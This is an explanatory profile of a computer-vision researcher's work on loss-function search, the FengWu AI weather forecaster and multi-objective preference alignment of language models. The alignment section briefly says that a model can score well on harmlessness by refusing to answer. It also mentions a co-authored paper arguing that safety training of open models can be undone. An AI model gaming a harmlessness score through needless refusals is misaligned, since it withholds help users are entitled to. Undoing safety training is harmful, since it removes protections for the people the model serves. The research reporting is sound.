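An early example is *AM-LFS* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), which searches for a loss function. A loss function measures the error in a network's answer, and training tries to reduce that error. The usual choice for classification is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Researchers have devised many variants by hand, such as focal loss, which was designed for object detection and multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^α so that easy examples count for less. An example with p = 0.5 has 6.6 times the loss of one with p = 0.9 under the usual formula, and about 164 times under focal loss with α = 2.

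AM-LFS covers several such variants with one formula,

loss = −log τ(pₜ).

Here the function t adjusts the image's score for its correct class before the network computes the probability pₜ, and the function τ adjusts the probability itself. The slope of t controls how strongly training draws images of one class together, relative to pushing other classes away. The slope of τ controls the balance between easy and hard examples. Each function consists of six straight segments, each with its own slope and offset, so 24 numbers define a loss function, and the aim of the search is to find good values for them.

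It does so while the network trains. At the start of each pass through the training data, AM-LFS draws 32 sets of numbers at random around a current mean, μ. It makes 32 copies of the network, trains each for one pass with its own loss function, and scores them on separate validation images. The score R is accuracy for image classification and a similar measure for other tasks. All copies then take on the weights of the best one, and the mean moves according to a rule called REINFORCE:

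new μ = μ + η · average of Rᵢ · ∇log g(θᵢ).

θᵢ is the i-th set of numbers, g is the bell curve they come from, and η sets the size of the step. For a bell curve, the ∇log g term points from μ towards θᵢ. Suppose there are only two copies, a slope has a mean of 1.0, and the copies try 1.2 and 0.8. If 1.2 does better, the rescaled scores are +1 and −1. The average is then proportional to (1 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.2)) / 2 = 0.2, so the mean moves up.

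Li and colleagues report that the losses found by their search outperform hand-designed ones on four datasets for image classification, face recognition and re-identifying people across cameras. None of the four tests object detection, so the paper doesn't show that a searched loss improves a detector. The method avoids retraining at the end, but every pass through the data requires 32 times the usual computation. Repeatedly keeping the best of 32 copies of the model could help with any loss function, so a comparison would have to give the hand-designed loss the same 32 attempts to isolate the value of the search.

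The AM-LFS paper cites earlier work in which a "teacher" model adjusted the loss while a "student" trained, and presents its own contribution as a more general search space and an efficient way to explore it. CUHK's page makes a broader claim, describing AM-LFS as the first deep-learning method to learn loss functions from data automatically. Ouyang, from Sydney, is the last of seven authors, and the other six worked at SenseTime.

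The design that won in 2016 had a separate stage for candidate boxes and averaged six large models, and detection has since moved away from it. Zeng and colleagues had already noted that detectors such as YOLO could do without candidate boxes. The only 2015 contest entry labelled as YOLO scored an uncompetitive 14.3%, though one team's result is weak evidence about the method. By 2026, many pedestrian detectors started from a YOLO model, including DensePed-Lite.

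## Weather forecasting and language-model alignment at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Ouyang went after Sydney, works on language models and on AI for science. Its main science project in 2026 is 书生·端砚 (Shusheng Duanyan), a platform meant to take research from hypothesis to physical experiment. The director, Zhou Bowen, presented it in July as the successor to a 2025 platform (Fan and Jiang, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*). He also said that committees chosen by young researchers help set each field's direction and allocate its resources. In a September speech, Zhou said that a Wuhan University group had used the platform to shorten an electrochemistry project from 5–10 years to 1–2 years (Zhou, 2026, *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革*).

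### FengWu

Ouyang's best-known work at the laboratory is FengWu, which forecasts global weather up to 14 days ahead. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) released it that April. Lei Bai led the project and shares first authorship with Kang Chen, Tao Han and Junchao Gong. Ouyang is listed last of the 14 authors, a position often given to a senior researcher. Bai, Han, Rui Su and Yuanzheng Ci had already written computer-vision papers with him, so part of the team seems to have moved with him from computer vision to weather forecasting.

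A traditional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations of physics to move it forward. FengWu instead learns from past weather data to predict the next state. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 divides the globe into a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. At each point, FengWu uses temperature, humidity, two components of wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) at 37 levels of the atmosphere, plus four values near the surface. These 189 values per point, which do not include rainfall, total about 196 million for each moment.

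Chen and colleagues trained FengWu on data from 1979 to 2015, used data from 2016 and 2017 to check progress, and tested it on data from 2018. FengWu takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as the next input, so a 10-day forecast takes 40 steps.

Such a grid is much like a photograph to a neural network, but with 189 colour channels rather than three, and earlier AI forecasting models stacked all the variables together in this way. FengWu instead has six separate encoders, one for the surface values and one for each of the five atmospheric variables. A transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to which others, combines the encoders' outputs, and six decoders produce the forecasts.

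Some of these variables are harder to predict than others, so training has to decide how much each error should count. GraphCast, the Google DeepMind system that was FengWu's main rival, used weights that its designers had set by hand. FengWu learns them. For every true value x it outputs a forecast m and an estimate s of the likely size of the error, and training minimizes the loss for a bell curve with that centre and width. Leaving out a constant, this is

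loss = (x − m)² / 2s² + log s.

A large s makes the first term smaller, so errors on difficult variables count for less. The second term stops s from growing without limit. If the error is 2, the loss is 2.00 with s = 1, 1.19 with s = 2 and 1.51 with s = 4, so the loss is lowest when s equals the size of the error. AM-LFS, the loss search that Ouyang co-wrote in 2019, needed 32 copies of a network to find its settings, while FengWu finds its weights in a single training run.

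Small errors build up over 40 steps, which is the harder problem. If a network is trained only on real weather, its training inputs never contain its own errors, but in a forecast every input after the first step does. The GraphCast team dealt with this by training on chains of up to 12 steps. That takes a lot of memory, because the correction has to pass back through the whole chain.

FengWu uses a replay buffer, an idea from reinforcement learning, to store the model's earlier forecasts. Training draws its inputs partly from the buffer and partly from ERA5. If the buffer holds a forecast for noon on Tuesday that is one degree too warm over Shanghai, FengWu predicts 6 p.m. from it, and training compares the result with the real weather at 6 p.m., which trains the network to correct the error. The new forecast goes into the buffer and may later be the input for predicting midnight. Over time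 the buffer fills with forecasts many steps removed from real data, yet training never handles more than one step at once. When Chen and colleagues removed the buffer, errors grew much faster with the length of the forecast. They report no such test for the separate encoders or the learned weights, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

FengWu beat GraphCast on 80% of 880 forecast targets. The two were about equal for the first five days, except in surface temperature, and FengWu was more accurate after that. At 10 days, its typical error in geopotential at the 500 hPa pressure level, about 5.5 km up, was 651 m²/s² against GraphCast's 733, or 66 metres of height against 75. Both systems started from ERA5, so the comparison is fair in that important respect.

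FengWu produces a 10-day forecast in less than 30 seconds on one graphics processor. By the paper's estimate, this uses about 12 kilojoules, roughly one two-thousandth of the energy of one run of ECMWF's physical model. That estimate excludes training, which took 17 days on 32 processors. At the same power rating, training used as much energy as about 700 runs of the physical model. FengWu can't fully replace that model because it relies on ECMWF's system for its starting conditions.

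### What "skilful" means beyond 10 days

The paper's title speaks of pushing the "skillful" forecast beyond 10 days. The measure behind this is the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), which compares the forecast departures from normal weather with the observed ones. If o is the observed departure at a place and f is the forecast one, then

ACC = sum of o·f / √(sum of o² × sum of f²).

The real calculation also gives less weight to points near the poles, where the grid is denser. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one unrelated to the weather scores about 0. Here are four places with invented temperatures, in degrees above or below normal:

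| Place | Observed | Forecast made 5 days ahead | Forecast made 12 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| D | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| ACC | | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Forecasters usually count a score above 0.6 as skilful, so only the five-day forecast would qualify. FengWu's average score stayed above 0.6 for 10.75 days for geopotential at 500 hPa and for 11.5 days for surface temperature. The 500 hPa map shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather, so a forecast can be skilful on day 10 without being much use for planning an outdoor event.

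ECMWF's main single forecast reached 9.25 days on the same measure, according to *FuXi* (2023), a paper on a rival Chinese system. That would make FengWu's advantage a day and a half, but some of it comes from better starting data. FengWu started from ERA5, which is released about five days late and includes observations that arrive after a live forecast has to begin. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that the score depends on how one calculates normal weather, which makes comparisons between papers less reliable.

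FengWu's claim to be first also applies only to single forecasts by an AI system. Weather centres also run their models many times from slightly different starting points and average the results. *FuXi* reports 10.5 skilful days at 500 hPa for its own system, but finds that ECMWF's average was slightly better beyond day nine. Traditional forecasting had therefore probably already passed 10 days by averaging.

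A live test gives some support to the longer range. *A study of the extended-range weather forecasts by artificial intelligence models* (He and Chan, 2025) followed FengWu and Huawei's Pangu-Weather in real time, focusing on significant weather in eastern and southern China. It concluded that AI models may extend forecasts a couple of days beyond the usual 10, though only on some measures of skill.

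### Use by weather services

The Chinese University of Hong Kong lists FengWu as operationally deployed at the China Meteorological Administration, the Shanghai Meteorological Bureau and the Hong Kong Observatory. The Observatory's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting* confirms the Hong Kong deployment. The Observatory has run FengWu in real time since mid-2023, along with FuXi, Pangu-Weather and later ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, and its forecasters consult these alongside traditional models. It added FengWu's 15-day forecasts to its public website in June 2025 (*More computer model forecast products available on "Earth Weather"*).

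The evidence for the other two services is indirect. FengWu's use at the Shanghai bureau is plausible because Leiming Ma, one of its authors, worked there. The national administration chose FengWu as one of 14 models in a competition that drew entries from 35 institutions, but this doesn't establish that it uses the model daily. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) also mentions an "operationally deployed" version, without naming the service. FengWu's developers trained that version further on ECMWF's live analyses from 2017 to 2021, which was sensible because ERA5 arrives too late for a real forecast. The public version lacks this extra training and covers 13 levels of the atmosphere instead of 37.

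The Hong Kong Observatory's *Location-specific Automatic Weather Forecast using AI Weather Model* describes a trial in which a combination of FengWu and three other AI models cut the error in forecasts of the daily minimum temperature by about 3% to 16%. The trial didn't measure FengWu's contribution separately. The Observatory's *How to interpret computer model weather forecasts* reports that about nine days before Super Typhoon Ragasa made landfall in September 2025, FengWu and two ECMWF models forecast an intense storm while others forecast a weak one. Ragasa did become severe enough for the city's highest warning, but a single storm is limited evidence. In general, the Observatory finds that AI models make larger errors than traditional ones in forecasting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

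### Newer forecasting systems

FengWu's design is now more than three years old. The journal version, *The operational medium-range deterministic weather forecasting can be extended...* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025, again with Ouyang as last author. By then the laboratory and its partners had built FengWu-GHR, which reduces the grid spacing to 9 km. *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives its skilful range as 11 days, and The Star's *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons* (2026) gives 11.25. A Hong Kong headline, The Standard's *CUHK's AI weather forecasting system FengWu achieves 11.25-day accuracy*, attributes the system to Ouyang's university, but the 2023 paper lists no author from CUHK.

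*FengWu-W2S* (2024) extends the method to six weeks. It beats earlier AI and physical models over that range, but by weeks five and six its temperature forecasts over land are generally worse than assuming the seasonal average.

Much of the recent work aims to make forecasts sharper. When a storm's position is uncertain, a smooth average over the possible positions gives a smaller squared error than a sharp storm in the wrong place, so models trained to reduce average error tend to blur extremes. *FuXi-2.1*, from Fudan University and SAIS, treats this as the main failing of AI forecasts and reports much sharper output, with better detection of heavy rain and strong wind and about the same average error as the first FuXi. FengWu probably blurs extremes too, given how it was trained.

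Li, Gong and Cao (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"*, report that Fengqing, another Chinese model, improved on ECMWF's score for heavy-rain forecasts three to seven days ahead by up to 44%, but still underestimated typhoon intensity. FengWu remains useful as one model among several. Its 2023 lead over GraphCast is weak evidence of how it would perform against these newer systems.

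### Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

Ouyang has also worked on alignment, the training of AI systems to behave as their developers or users intend. The main paper is *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), with Zhanhui Zhou and Jie Liu as equally contributing first authors. Ouyang is sixth of seven authors and one of two corresponding authors, with Chao Yang, so he probably had a supervising role. The "Ouyang" in "Ouyang et al., 2022", a standard reference on training models from human feedback, is a different researcher, Long Ouyang.

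The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without drifting too far from the original model. A single reward model represents the average person, but people want different things, and some goals conflict. A developer who wants several models with different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness can train a reward model for each goal and add their scores with different weights. Each new balance needs another round of reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

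Zhou and colleagues avoid that step by extending direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that other researchers had developed for a single goal. DPO rests on a mathematical fact about the best possible model for a given reward. The difference in reward between two answers, A and B, can be read from how far training has changed their probabilities:

G = β · [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))].

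Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With two goals, G should equal the weighted sum of the difference in helpfulness and the difference in harmlessness. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and H the harmlessness score of A minus that of B, taken from a reward model trained beforehand. The helpfulness difference must then be (G − (1 − w)H) / w. If A is the answer that people judged more helpful, the loss is

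loss = −log σ((G − (1 − w)H) / w),

with the same σ as in the pedestrian model. When w = 1 the harmlessness term disappears and the formula is ordinary DPO.

Suppose someone asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without permission. Answer A explains how, and answer B declines and suggests asking the neighbour. Let A be 2 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless, with β = 0.5. The best model for each weight then changes the odds of giving A instead of B as follows:

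| Weight on helpfulness | Combined difference, G | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 55 times higher |
| 0.8 | 1 | 7.4 times higher |
| 0.6 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | −1 | 7.4 times lower |
| 0.2 | −2 | 55 times lower |

This stage uses only helpfulness labels, yet training on labels that favour A can make the model choose B, the safer answer. With a 2-point difference in helpfulness, about 88% of people would pick A as the more helpful answer. At w = 0.4 and before any training, G is 0, so the formula predicts that 99% would pick A. Training has to lower G to −1 to bring the prediction down to 88%, and at that value the model favours B.

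Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for the two goals. They trained models at six weights from 0 to 1 and plotted the helpfulness of each against its harmlessness. The method achieved a trade-off at least as good as reinforcement learning's and consistently better than that of two simpler extensions of DPO. It did better than reinforcement learning on helpfulness but slightly worse on harmlessness, possibly because a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to answer. Training one model took 4.0 hours of processor time, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. In a second task, answering questions at length from a given text, it took 9.4 hours instead of 34.0.

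The saving in computation is the best supported of these results. The evidence on quality is weaker because no people judged the answers. One experiment used existing reward models for both the training labels and the final scores, and another used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. The method also assumes that a weighted sum can describe what people want, which isn't true of someone who would reject any answer above a certain level of danger, however helpful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they tested no more than three goals at once.

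Ouyang is also a co-author of *Emulated Disalignment* (2024), which argued that the safety training of openly released language models can be undone.

### Public statements and recent papers

Ouyang's public statements about AI for science are brief and mostly descriptive. The abstract of his November 2024 astronomy talk describes it as "a powerful tool for addressing complex scientific challenges" and cites successes in physics, biology, drug design and weather forecasting. He planned to present his group's recent work on materials, biology and weather, and to discuss the field's challenges, which the abstract does not specify. In 2023 he explained that FengWu is named after a Han dynasty wind gauge, according to PreventionWeb's *How does AI aid forecasting amid extreme weather events?* The talks on his home page are all about vision or deep learning.

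Ouyang has no known public statement on AI risk or governance in Chinese or English, though there may be one in a talk or interview that is hard to find online. He co-authored two alignment papers, but both are technical and have several authors, so they don't establish his own views. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, does speak about governance. In the July interview he compared AI development to climbing a mountain, where every step up needs safe footing, but nothing connects that view to Ouyang.

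Neither Ouyang's home page nor CUHK's list has anything newer than the original FengWu paper, so his own selection of his main recent papers isn't public. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 are certainly his: the journal version of FengWu from July 2025 and the research-agent paper *Video-DeepResearch* from August 2026.
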